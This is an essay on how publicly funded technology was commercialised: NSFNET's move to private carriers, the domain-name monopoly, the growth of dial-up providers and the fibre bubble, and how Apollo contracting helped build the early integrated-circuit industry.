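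The CIX members replied that ANS was exploiting a position the government had given it. Rivals had to accept ANS's prices or lose commercial access to the universities, while ANS competed with them for the same customers. At the hearing William Schrader, the head of PSI, compared the foundation's decision to "giving a federal park to K-mart". Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX, objected that the foundation had made important decisions without asking commercial carriers or the public.

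The two sides also disagreed about what it cost to carry business traffic. If a backbone costs $10 million a year and businesses send a tenth of the traffic, average-cost pricing charges them $1 million. When the lines have spare capacity, business packets add almost no cost, and the charge is mostly a tax on the new carriers' customers. When the lines are filling up, those packets bring forward the next upgrade, and the charge is easier to defend. The NSFNET backbone was filling up quickly, with traffic doubling every seven months in 1989, so ANS had a reasonable case for charging something, but a poor one for setting the price alone while selling a competing service.

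Customers were the first to suffer. Dialog, which sold access to databases, bought a connection from ANS CO+RE expecting to reach the whole internet. The connection initially reached about a quarter of it, because three-quarters of the regional networks had refused to sign ANS's agreement and ANS blocked commercial traffic to those networks.

ANS connected to CIX provisionally in June 1992, three months after the hearing, and formally joined in 1994. Kesan and Shah say that ANS held back competition for almost four years. That seems too long, since they count the months before CIX existed and the period when ANS and CIX were already exchanging traffic.

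Kesan and Shah's criticism of the foundation's conduct is stronger. Its Inspector General, whose 1993 review they summarise, found no record of why the foundation had let ANS sell commercial access, and no sign that anybody had reviewed the decision. The review also found that commercial use was consistent with the foundation's purpose. Kesan and Shah think the foundation should have invited bids for the commercial rights, which the 1987 agreement had not covered. Other carriers already in business could have competed for them. The informality that Braun had valued on technical questions served the foundation badly here, because the decision affected companies that were not represented at the partners' meetings.

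In 1992 Congress loosened NSFNET's acceptable use policy, allowing commercial traffic as long as it made the network more useful for research and education.

### From one backbone to several

Politicians of both parties had expected private companies to take over eventually. A 1989 bill from Senator Al Gore would have ended the government's role once commercial networks could meet researchers' needs. Senator Daniel Inouye, the main dissenter, proposed reserving part of the country's telecommunications capacity for non-commercial use but found almost no support.

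Nobody had said how the transfer should work. At a workshop at Harvard in March 1990, Wolff suggested subsidising the users of networks instead of the carriers, so that universities would become customers. The foundation adopted this idea and published a draft plan in 1992, which drew more than 240 pages of comments. The final version came out in May 1993. Regional networks would receive declining payments for four years to buy service from commercial carriers. To qualify, a carrier had to connect to the network access points, shared sites where separately owned networks could exchange traffic. The foundation would keep only a small, very fast network for researchers with special needs, and MCI won the contract to run it.

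Sprint ran the access point for New York, MFS the one for Washington, Ameritech the one for Chicago and Pacific Bell the one for California. Having several backbones also required a way for them to exchange information about which addresses each could reach. Engineers from IBM and the router maker Cisco had sketched the Border Gateway Protocol for this purpose on a napkin, and NSFNET had been the first network to use it in regular service. The internet's networks still use it to exchange this information.

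*Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) is Merit's inside account of the move. The regional networks were supposed to leave the backbone by 31 October 1994, but none met the deadline. New switches in Chicago and California did not work well enough to carry the traffic, so both sites opened with older equipment. Most regional networks chose MCI or Sprint. In April 1995 Merit announced it would cut the remaining connections nine days early to find out who still depended on them. Several networks said they would lose their internet connection altogether, and Merit made separate arrangements for them. The backbone closed on 30 April with little disruption.

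The foundation stopped sponsoring the access points in 1996. It had given carriers places to connect their networks, but had set no general rule about whom they must exchange traffic with, or at what price. Before the handover, Kapor had proposed three ways to set one: a condition in the foundation's own agreements, an order from a regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission, or a binding agreement among the carriers. The foundation adopted none.

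### The domain-name monopoly

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the domain name system translates names that people can remember into those numbers. Each name can have only one holder, so somebody has to keep a list. Jon Postel began keeping one for the ARPANET in the early 1970s, as a graduate student. In January 1993 the foundation gave the job of registering names to a company called Network Solutions, under another cooperative agreement. Network Solutions also ran the main copy of the root, the file at the top of the system. Froomkin (2000), a law professor, says that control of this file brings "singular power in cyberspace".

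In 1995 the technology contractor SAIC bought Network Solutions for $3.9 million, according to Kesan and Shah. Later that year the foundation amended the agreement to let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each name. The fee made some sense, because businesses were registering names and taxpayers had no obvious reason to pay for them, but a company that wanted a name ending in .com could not get one from anyone else. By January 1996 others were running experimental registries, and that May Postel proposed fifty new registries with three new endings each. He lacked the authority to create them, and Network Solutions, would-be competitors and some trademark owners opposed a later, more modest plan.

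Control passed to the Commerce Department and then, in part, to ICANN, a new non-profit. Under agreements in 1999, other firms could sell .com names, but Network Solutions kept the underlying registry. In March 2000 VeriSign agreed to buy Network Solutions for $21 billion. The price shows how much investors thought a monopoly on registration was worth, but it is a poor measure of what customers had overpaid because the deal came at the height of a stock-market boom.

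A single registry for each domain ending was technically convenient, but the foundation did not have to let one company control both the registry and its prices. It could have invited new bids every few years or let several sellers share one registry from the start. Instead, as with ANS, it let an existing contractor start charging commercial customers without giving other companies the same opportunity.

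### Should the foundation have set rules?

Kesan and Shah accept that private carriers should have taken over and consider the planning after 1992 procedurally sound, but they criticise the lack of a rule requiring carriers to interconnect. They imagine a city with two telephone companies that do not connect, one of which has 90 per cent of the subscribers. New customers choose the larger company because they can call more people on it, and it has no reason to connect with the smaller one. If both must connect, customers of either can call everybody, and the companies have to compete on price and service. Large internet carriers had the same advantage over small ones, and Kesan and Shah blame it for five companies controlling 80 per cent of the backbone by 2000. They add that the foundation ignored warnings about the access points, which became congested. A NASA official had told it in 1992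 that leaving out performance requirements would be "sheer negligence".

Perlman, writing just before the handover, expected bargaining to be enough. A regional network that disliked one carrier's terms could go to another, join an exchange or lease its own line, and any price above cost would encourage people to find a way around it. CIX had found a way around ANS. Perlman's argument depends on networks having several routes, and it is less convincing if the few largest carriers exchange traffic freely with each other but refuse newcomers.

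Later defenders disagreed with Kesan and Shah about the facts. Michael Kende of the Federal Communications Commission argued in 2000 that competition among backbones made a rule unnecessary, though Kesan and Shah reply that he offers no evidence of it. They also quote the economist Shane Greenstein's more favourable verdict that the foundation "got it right, but they also got quite lucky". Greenstein was writing about the firms that sold internet access to the public, where entry was much easier than in long-distance carriage, so both judgements can be correct for the part of the market they describe.

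Wolff defended the withdrawal on budget grounds. The foundation had once paid for campus computing centres and stopped when universities could buy computing on the market. He thought it should treat networks the same way, since money spent on an ordinary commercial service could not be spent on something new. This is a good reason to stop paying for a backbone, but it does not explain why the foundation set so few conditions as it left. It was still paying the regional networks, and already required carriers that wanted their business to connect to the access points. It could easily have required those carriers to exchange traffic on fair terms as well, but it lost that leverage as the payments ran out.

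## The commercial internet, private investment on public protocols

When the National Science Foundation closed its backbone in April 1995, the private carriers that replaced it were already signing up people who had no interest in supercomputers. Many of them came for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had developed at CERN, a laboratory also funded by governments, in this case European ones. On 30 April 1993 CERN put a simple web browser, a server program and the library of code they shared in the public domain. The announcement, reprinted in CERN's *Licensing the Web*, said "CERN relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code" and let anyone use, change or distribute it. The CERN Courier traces the release to CERN's founding convention, which obliges the laboratory to make its results generally available.

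Earlier in 1993 the University of Minnesota had announced fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular. The fees probably helped the web overtake it, though the web was also more flexible.

Because the code was in the public domain, a company could improve it and sell the result as its own closed product. To guard against this, CERN kept the copyright on its new server software in November 1994 and issued it under an open-source licence. The licence gave only slight protection, since companies could still sell modified versions on their own terms if they credited CERN.

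### From Mosaic to Netscape

In 1993 a student team at the University of Illinois, home of one of the supercomputer centres that NSFNET linked, released Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to ordinary users. The university licensed Mosaic to many firms, but this caused little excitement. Marc Andreessen, one of Mosaic's programmers, then joined the entrepreneur Jim Clark to start Netscape, which wrote a new browser and released it at the end of 1994. Netscape sold shares to the public in August 1995, and the price more than doubled on the first day.

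Public money had funded the prototype and the programmers' training, and investors paid to turn the idea into a product. Netscape's early shareholders made a great deal of money, but they could not keep rivals out, because anyone could write a browser. Microsoft based its browser on licensed Mosaic code and gave it away with Windows, which put it on nearly every new personal computer. No other company could distribute a browser that widely. In 1998 Netscape agreed to sell itself to America Online (AOL).

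### Why thousands of firms could sell access

Most households reached the web through an internet service provider, a company that connected them over their telephone line. The customer's modem dialled a local number, a computer at the other end checked the account, and a router passed the traffic to a backbone carrier. Universities had run the same equipment for their students. Greenstein (2001) explains in *Commercialization of the Internet* that a new provider needed little more than this equipment and billing software. Several hundred customers were enough to support an office and a fast backbone connection. At the usual $20 a month, 400 customers brought in $8,000.

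Telephone prices favoured small firms. Short local calls were usually free in the United States, while calls over about thirty miles were billed by the minute. A national company therefore needed a number in every calling area, but a computer shop in a small town needed only one.

In *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, Oxman (1999) credits much of this growth to decisions by the Federal Communications Commission, where he was a lawyer. In 1968 the commission struck down AT&T's ban on attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, and in 1975 it set technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. Customers could then plug in a modem without AT&T's permission. In the Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings that began in 1966, the commission regulated the telephone line but not the data services that ran over it. A telephone company that wanted to sell data services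 had to use a separate affiliate and offer competitors the same lines on the same terms. The commission later dropped the affiliate requirement but still required telephone companies to sell lines to rivals.

The Federal Communications Commission made the decision that most directly affected prices in 1983, when it exempted data services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies. At a hypothetical cent a minute, a customer online for thirty hours a month would have cost the provider $18, almost the whole subscription. In Britain, customers did pay by the minute for local calls. Oxman reports that American providers took in more than $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion in all of Europe. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the telephone rules, because Americans also owned more computers and found more to read online in their own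 language.

Antitrust law had also held AT&T back. A 1956 settlement with the Justice Department confined the company to regulated communications, which is why it could not sell computing services and why it licensed Unix to universities cheaply. A second settlement broke AT&T up in 1984. AT&T kept the long-distance business, and seven regional companies took over most local lines. Those companies could not sell information services until 1991, and they had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms. That duty made it much easier for MCI and Sprint to grow into backbone carriers.

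Nobody wrote these rules with the internet in mind. The commission extended to internet providers an exemption meant for a much smaller business, and few people noticed at the time. Greenstein (2004), in *The Economic Geography of Internet Infrastructure in the United States*, collected counts of providers from handbooks and trade directories:

| Date | Internet providers in North America |
|---|---|
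| 1992 | 45 |
| 1994 | 86 |
| Autumn 1996 | 2,934 |
| January 1998 | 4,167 |

The directories probably missed firms in the early years, so some of the growth may reflect better listings. But a separate count of local dial-up numbers also rose, from 12,000 in autumn 1996 to more than 65,000 two years later. By then 92 per cent of Americans could reach at least seven providers with a short local call, and fewer than 5 per cent could reach none. The poorest and most thinly populated counties still lagged behind.

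AT&T's entry in 1995 was a good test of how open the market was. The company had a famous name and national coverage, and it soon had a million customers, yet small firms kept arriving. This ease of entry gave almost everybody a choice of provider, but customers were spread unevenly. By the end of the decade AOL served close to half of American households that were online, while the thousands of small local firms together served about a quarter.

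Greenstein saw some luck in the foundation's success, because it opened the network to business just as the web appeared. The web gave access providers something to sell besides email and file transfers.

### The fibre boom

Selling dial-up access took little capital, but laying long-distance cable took a great deal. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to new competitors, and investors were hearing that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate and about sixteenfold at the actual one.

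Forecasters made another mistake when they applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for about a tenth of the capacity in use, and telephone calls and private data lines for about 45 per cent each. Internet traffic was doubling every year, but private lines were growing by 40 per cent a year and calls by 10 per cent. At those rates, total demand would grow about fourfold in four years.

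Capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years, while the length of fibre in the ground grew only fivefold. The rest came from new equipment that sent many colours of light down each strand, multiplying its capacity by about a hundred. Every company that laid cable for the expected traffic was therefore also competing with existing cables upgraded with better electronics.

Companies also duplicated each other's work. A consultant told Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company in Washington was laying fibre beside what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging. But according to the abstract of *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, the mileage companies advertised is a poor measure of the long-distance networks, because many had swapped or leased capacity on one another's routes and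 several firms counted the same cable. The paper found excessive entry in those swaps and leases but not in the physical building.

Estimates of how much fibre was in use varied just as widely. Newspapers, including The Seattle Times in *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002), reported that 95 per cent of it was dark, meaning that it carried no light. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* explains that a Merrill Lynch figure of 3 per cent, which some readers took as support for this, was the average share of capacity carrying active traffic. It left out the roughly 40 per cent that networks typically reserve in case a line fails. The same Merrill Lynch study estimated that 35 per cent of carriers' fibre was lit, as Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* points out. Laying fibre costs far more than leaving spare strands in the trench, so it was sensible to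 leave some dark, and prices are better evidence of a glut.

Prices for network capacity fell fast. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Light Reading reported figures from the research firm TeleGeography showing that lease prices on long-haul routes fell by an average of 70 per cent within two years.

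The companies had borrowed against the old prices. *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002), a statement to the Senate by the commission's chairman, put the industry's debts at nearly $1 trillion worldwide. This figure, the best-known measure of the boom, overstates borrowing for cable because companies also borrowed to buy radio spectrum, foreign businesses and each other. The industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years, and nearly 500,000 Americans had lost their jobs. By 2002 more than sixty telecommunications companies had gone bankrupt, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM. Among them was PSINet, which had fought ANS over commercial traffic. WorldCom, which by then owned UUNET, MCI and ANS's network, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting to accounting fraud.

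### Who lost and who gained

Some of the networks sold for a small fraction of their cost. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million in 2003 for control of Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network. Two Indian groups bought undersea systems, with Reliance paying $207 million for FLAG Telecom and a Tata company paying $130 million for a network that had cost Tyco more than $2 billion. Level 3, an American carrier that survived the crash, absorbed several former competitors, and Google acquired unused fibre for its own network.

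The old fibre may have been worth less to later users than these sales suggest. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko (2023) had the impression that much of the fibre laid around 2000 was never lit, because better fibre came on the market. Companies reused some of the empty conduits, pulling the new fibre through without digging again. He asked other members for firm data, so this is an informed guess.

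The $2 trillion fall in share prices is a poor measure of waste, since much of that value was only ever a forecast. The labour and materials spent on cable nobody used were a real loss to the economy. The price cuts mostly moved money from owners to customers. A buyer who paid $1.8 million for a line that used to cost $12 million saved $10.2 million, and shareholders and lenders lost about the same amount. The economy gained when cheap capacity carried traffic that would not have existed at the old price.

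Those gains took time to reach homes because most of the new fibre did not run all the way to them. In 2002, according to Powell, only about 14 million of the 65 million American households that paid for internet access had broadband.

### Concentration above and below the protocols

The internet's protocols are still open. Kende (2025) estimates in *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* that the internet now joins about 90,000 independent networks. These networks exchange traffic under two kinds of private contract. In peering, networks of similar standing carry each other's traffic, often for free. In transit, one network pays another for access to the rest of the internet. The number of websites has risen from 2,738 at the end of 1994 to 1.1 billion.

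But the protocols only move data and display pages. They provide no way to find a page or keep a list of friends, and private companies filled those gaps with services they owned. Social media is the simplest case. Email users can write to people on other providers because the providers share a protocol. Facebook opened no equivalent connection to its rivals, so people joined the network their friends already used. This gives the larger network the same advantage as the larger telephone company in Kesan and Shah's imaginary city.

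Search does not lock users in this way, and they can switch in seconds. But a large search engine learns from its users' queries and clicks, and it can afford to pay to be the default, which most people never change. Google paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make it the default on phones and browsers. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google, which handled nearly 90 per cent of American searches in 2020, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

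The market for cloud services, which rent out computers and storage over the internet, became concentrated for reasons closer to those in the cable business. Data centres are expensive, large buyers get better prices for equipment, and customers who have built their software around one supplier's tools have to rewrite some of it to leave. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now receive well over half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, and all three are among the largest investors in AI data centres.

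Home broadband lost the rule that had created competition in dial-up. In 1999 the commission decided not to make cable companies open their lines to other internet providers, and in 2005 it released telephone companies from a similar duty on their broadband lines. An article in the magazine Regulation (2005) defended the change, arguing that independent providers added nothing to a broadband connection. This was partly true, because the line's owner did the technical work that the dial-up provider used to do. But customers lost the choice between companies using the same line. A household's options now depend on how many companies have built a line to its street, and a second company has to pay nearly the full cost of digging but gets only a share of the customers.

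According to the Fiber Broadband Association, a trade group, fibre networks passed 84.6 million American homes in 2025, or 98.4 million if a home is counted once for each network that reaches it. The difference is 13.8 million, so at least 84 per cent of those homes had only one fibre company.

Many of these homes can also buy cable, wireless or satellite service. *Broadband Competition 2024 Update* (Fruits, Manne and colleagues, 2024) found that more households had several providers than three years earlier, with higher speeds and lower prices. ITIF's *Broadband Convergence Is Creating More Competition* (2025) objects to the usual American test for broadband, 100 megabits a second for downloads and 20 for uploads, because the upload requirement often excludes wireless and satellite services that could meet a household's needs. That objection is fair for a family that mostly watches films,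 but someone who sends large files from home has fewer suitable alternatives.

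## Apollo, government purchasing for a single goal

Project Apollo, which landed twelve Americans on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, cost about a thousand times Press's estimate for the ARPANET. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the civilian agency that Congress created in 1958, funded the project and was its only customer. Unlike ARPA, which had paid researchers to find out what a network could do, NASA paid companies to deliver one result by a fixed date.

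### The political purpose

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, and a few days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy asked for "a space program which promises dramatic results in which we could win". According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a crewed Moon landing since 1959. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

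Historians generally think the Cold War drove Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon far more than science did. In *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), Walter McDougall contrasted Kennedy with President Eisenhower, who "did not commit the nation to an all-out race" (quoted in Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's *Moonshot*, 2023). McDougall argued that with Apollo the American government took up the Soviet habit of directing technology for national prestige, and he disliked the change. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, counts Apollo a success because it showed, as Kennedy wanted, that the United States could beat the Soviet Union. But he also regards the decision as an anomaly, produced by a crisis that soon passed, and thinks NASA was wrong to expect that kind of support again.

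### What it cost

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo from 1960 to 1973. Launch vehicles cost $9.4 billion, spacecraft $8.1 billion, and development and operations $3.1 billion. The other $5.2 billion went to buildings, salaries and overhead. With Gemini, a series of practice flights in Earth orbit, and the robotic craft that scouted the Moon, the total was $28 billion, more than half of everything NASA spent in those years.

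The Planetary Society puts the $25.8 billion at about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. It uses NASA's New Start Index, which tracks the cost of aerospace projects and multiplies Apollo's spending by about 12. Kantor and Whalley multiply NASA's 1966 budget by about 8.6 to express it in 2021 dollars, and inflation between 2021 and 2025 explains only part of the difference. The higher multiplier is a better guide to what the same work would cost now, and the lower one to what taxpayers gave up.

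NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961, about 0.9 per cent of federal spending, to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 per cent. The 1966 peak covers all of NASA's work, including satellites and aeronautics. By 1970 the share had fallen to 1.9 per cent, and it stayed at or below 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century.

Spending on Apollo peaked three years before the first landing, while engineers were still solving the hardest problems. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), the Planetary Society's head of space policy credits this early surge with much of Apollo's success. NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, has received roughly the same amount each year, whatever problems it faced.

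### Cost-plus contracts

NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, disliked adding people to the government payroll and thought contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry. The agency therefore bought most of the work from private firms. Between 1960 and 1965 its own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300, while the number of contractor employees working on NASA projects grew from 30,500 to 376,700. Universities supplied less than 2 per cent of the workforce. The ten largest contractors, among them North American Aviation, Boeing and Grumman, received nearly 70 per cent of contract spending in 1965.

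Most of the big contracts were cost-plus, meaning NASA paid the company's costs plus a fee. In the First World War the government had often set the fee as a percentage of the cost, so a company earned more by spending more. Later contracts removed that incentive by fixing the fee in dollars. Suppose a company and NASA expect a job to cost $100 million and agree a fee of $7 million. If the job costs $150 million, NASA pays $157 million and the company still earns $7 million, so it neither gains nor loses by overspending.

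A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract makes the company share the difference between the estimated and actual cost. If its share is a tenth, the $50 million overrun cuts its fee from $7 million to $2 million, and finishing $20 million under the estimate would raise the fee to $9 million. The contracts for the stages of the Saturn V Moon rocket used both forms, according to *Incentive Provisions of Saturn V Stage Contracts*, a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Incentive terms depend on a sound original estimate, since a company that negotiates a high cost target can collect a bonus for ordinary performance.

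Either side would have found it difficult to set a fixed price. *The Jetmakers*, a history of American aircraft manufacturers, explains that after the Second World War the armed services meant to use cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts early in a programme, when an estimate could easily be 30 per cent out, and fixed prices for later production runs, once experience had shown what each aircraft cost. Apollo hardly reached that later phase, because NASA ordered only fifteen Saturn Vs and kept revising the spacecraft as it learned more about the mission.

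The guidance computer is a good example. The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received the programme's first contract, which set a tight deadline but gave little detail of what the computer had to do. Eldon Hall, who led the hardware design, later wrote that with complete specifications the designers might have decided that the technology of the early 1960s could not meet them. A sensible company would have refused to quote a fixed price for that job or asked for an enormous one. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes the computer's development.

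NASA took on the financial risk and kept close control of the work in return. In *The Program Management Concept*, Launius describes how Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman nuclear missile programme, set up a central office with authority over design, purchasing, testing and manufacture. Its managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked, so fixing one put pressure on the others. Kennedy had fixed the schedule and the astronauts' lives depended on reliability, so NASA mostly dealt with unexpected problems by spending more.

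This way of buying did little for competition among the main contractors. The firms that could build a rocket stage were already large, and NASA chose them for competence. Members of Congress complained that a handful of states got most of the money. NASA's purchasing did more for competition among the companies that made the components.

### Buying the first chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts transistors and other electronic parts into one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Earlier equipment used separate parts that workers wired together, and the connections often failed. Chips were expected to fail less often and weigh much less, which was important in missiles and spacecraft.

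In the 1950s the armed services paid for several approaches to making electronics smaller. The Army spent $26 million on stackable modules, the Navy worked on thin films, and the Air Force backed an idea called molecular electronics. None of these produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working one in 1958 with company money, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent the next year for a version that factories could mass-produce. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, quotes an MIT study which found that practically no major semiconductor invention came directly from a defence project.

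The foreword to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s booklet from Air Force Systems Command, attributes both the invention and the rapid growth of the chip to Defense Department policy, Air Force management and industry's response. It explains the growth well but the invention poorly. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract only after Kilby had demonstrated his chip there, although the company had military customers in mind from the start. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* compares the prospect of large orders to a prize. The government did not have to choose the winning design in advance, but companies had to believe it would buy whatever worked.

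Private customers were slow to buy chips. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. The government bought nearly all the early output, according to Slomovic's figures, which are estimates for the years up to 1964.

| Year | Total US chip sales | Sold to the federal government | Sold to others | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
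| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | none | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

The government's purchases rose every year, so its share fell only because other buyers arrived. By 1978 it was about 10 per cent.

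Apollo was the largest single user of chips through 1965, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. The first generation of its guidance computer used 200,000 chips. Laws says that the project consumed 60 per cent of American output in 1963, which is hard to reconcile with the sales data. At $20 to $30 each, the chips cost between $4 million and $6 million in total. Even if NASA's contractors had bought all of them in 1963, the chips would have accounted for 25 to 38 per cent of that year's sales by value.

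Hall had to argue for the chips. His team's first prototype used transistors and magnetic cores and filled six cabinets the size of refrigerators. In early 1962 he told an engineer to buy some Fairchild chips and "see if they are real". They arrived within days, and a test computer built with them ran two and a half times as fast. Rival computer makers objected that nobody had shown the chips to be reliable. NASA approved them on condition that MIT test them heavily and inspect the factories. Hall built nearly all of the computer's logic from one simple type of chip, which wasted some capacity but let his team test a single part in very large numbers.

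### Why the price fell

In 1959 the Navy ordered 64 handmade circuits from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each, and they didn't arrive until 1962. Fairchild charged $43.50 each for Hall's 100 samples that year, and then an average of $20 to $30 each for the bulk order. A 1965 trade article reprinted in RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry* projected that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

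Practice explains much of the decline. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative semiconductor output cut the cost of making each device by 20 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original total, would bring a $20 chip down to a little over $1. Early orders are therefore worth more to an industry than their dollar value suggests, because they pay for production while costs are still high. Large orders also made production problems urgent. When Fairchild could not meet demand in 1963, a technician suggested growing special silicon layers on the wafers, a method already used for transistors. The proportion of usable chips then rose more than 25-fold.

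Apollo shares the credit for creating the early chip market with the Minuteman II, a nuclear missile whose guidance system the Air Force also built with chips. Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design custom circuits for it, and Westinghouse supplied others. By 1965 the missile programme had overtaken Apollo as the biggest buyer of chips, so chip makers would have had a large government customer even without Apollo. Apollo probably gave them a head start of a year or two. It also gave them valuable publicity, since a chip that NASA trusted with astronauts' lives was easier to sell to commercial customers such as banks.

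### How second suppliers spread the know-how

The military's second-sourcing rule spread knowledge because a chip's developer had to give another company its designs and enough manufacturing know-how to make an identical chip. Small firms accepted this because customers were more willing to order a new product from them if an established company could also supply it. Serving as a second source for another company's chips also brought in cash while a firm built up its own products.

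Hall did much the same for Apollo, placing trial orders with five other companies. Only one, Transitron, delivered on time, which suggests that the process was hard to copy without help. In 1964 Philco, then a subsidiary of the Ford Motor Company, obtained a licence from Fairchild, set up a production line for Apollo and undercut the other bidders. It made most of the 800,000 chips for the second generation of the computer. By then commercial orders were keeping Fairchild busy, and the larger suppliers had lost interest in meeting NASA's strict requirements.

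The armed services also bought from newcomers. In 1959 new firms received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts in semiconductors but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. Mowery contrasts this with western Europe, where defence ministries mostly bought from established suppliers. Engineers who left Fairchild also spread knowledge. Lionel Kattner, who helped to design Fairchild's first chips, later founded Signetics, the first company devoted to integrated circuits. The AT&T antitrust settlement of 1956 had already made the basic transistor patents available to anyone at nominal rates. NASA and the military did not create this openness alone, but their orders helped to sustain the new companies.

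### Kantor and Whalley's test

Chips are one case, chosen because they turned out well. To find out whether the space race made the economy more productive in general, economists have to separate the effect of NASA's money from NASA's skill in picking firms that would have grown anyway. The best attempt is *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), published in the American Economic Review.

Kantor and Whalley started from declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. The Soviet programme needed many of the same things as the American one, but its choices did not depend on which American companies were promising. They compared the wording of the reports with American patents from before 1958 to identify the industries and counties that already had suitable skills when the race began. They then followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

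The method takes differences over time, between counties and between industries. For example, if the aircraft and electronics industries grew by 60 per cent after 1958 in counties with suitable patents and by 30 per cent elsewhere, the gap is 30 percentage points. The first counties may have been thriving in general, so the method subtracts the gap in industries that had little to do with space. If that gap is 10 points, the estimated effect of the space race is 20 points. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1958, which supports the comparison.

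In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the study, Kantor says industries that received NASA money grew by 35 to 50 per cent more in employment, output and capital. Other industries in the same counties did not gain, and neither did neighbouring counties. Firms grew larger but not measurably more productive. The effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although the benefits of a general-purpose technology ought to grow with time. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to output, a multiplier of 0.3. A summary from Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, gives the usual range for government spending as 0.6 to 0.8.

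The first version, a draft of July 2023, was more favourable. It described the economic effects as "meaningful", where the published article calls them "only modest". It gave a multiplier of 1.6, close to the 1.8 typical of studies of local government spending, and an annual rate of return of 77 per cent. It also found some support for calls for a new "Sputnik moment". Part of the difference may come from how the draft scaled up value added to total output, which also counts materials and parts bought from other firms. The abstract in a current listing of *Moonshot* (2023) has the later wording, so the two versions are easy to confuse. Neither version found any gain in productivity, which is the point that matters most here.

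That finding is consistent with the history of the chip. The study compares places, so it can only detect benefits that were larger in some places than in others. Chips became cheap for every manufacturer in the country, including those in the comparison group. The study also classed electronics as one of its two space industries, so the industry's growth appears as a direct effect of the spending. The draft lists as omissions work at universities and NASA's own centres, gains outside manufacturing and benefits abroad. The data also stop in 1992, before the surge in productivity from information technology. The study is strong evidence against the idea that Moon contracts enriched the regions around them, but much weaker evidence about benefits that spread everywhere.

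Kantor thinks the programme mostly combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". He would expect more from money spent on basic science. Whalley suggests judging a mission by how much people value completing it. A Moon landing has no market price, but some people value it very highly. NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who ranked the microchip among the century's ten most important developments but expected people to remember the century for space exploration.

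### What stayed and what ended

NASA's founding law gave the government the rights to inventions made under its contracts, though the administrator could waive them. The Army and Navy usually let contractors keep their patents. The number of patents that NASA owned or had funded rose from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969. Government ownership prevented a contractor from using a patent to shut out competitors, but much of what a company had learned was known only to its employees, and others could not use it without them. Many of the inventions, such as equipment for landing on the Moon, were also too specialised for other buyers.

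NASA still uses many of Apollo's launch sites, test stands and control centres. Houston gained a space industry when NASA built its centre for crewed flight there, and more than 125 technology firms opened offices in the city within five years.

In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA wrote of Apollo that "FY 1974 funding is not required". The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station that year, and the last of the smaller Saturn rockets flew in 1975. Satellites had paying customers by then, but only the government had a use for a rocket as large as the Saturn V, so no private company had a reason to keep the production line open. By 1988 NASA's contractors employed about 29,000 people on NASA work, less than a tenth of the 1965 figure.

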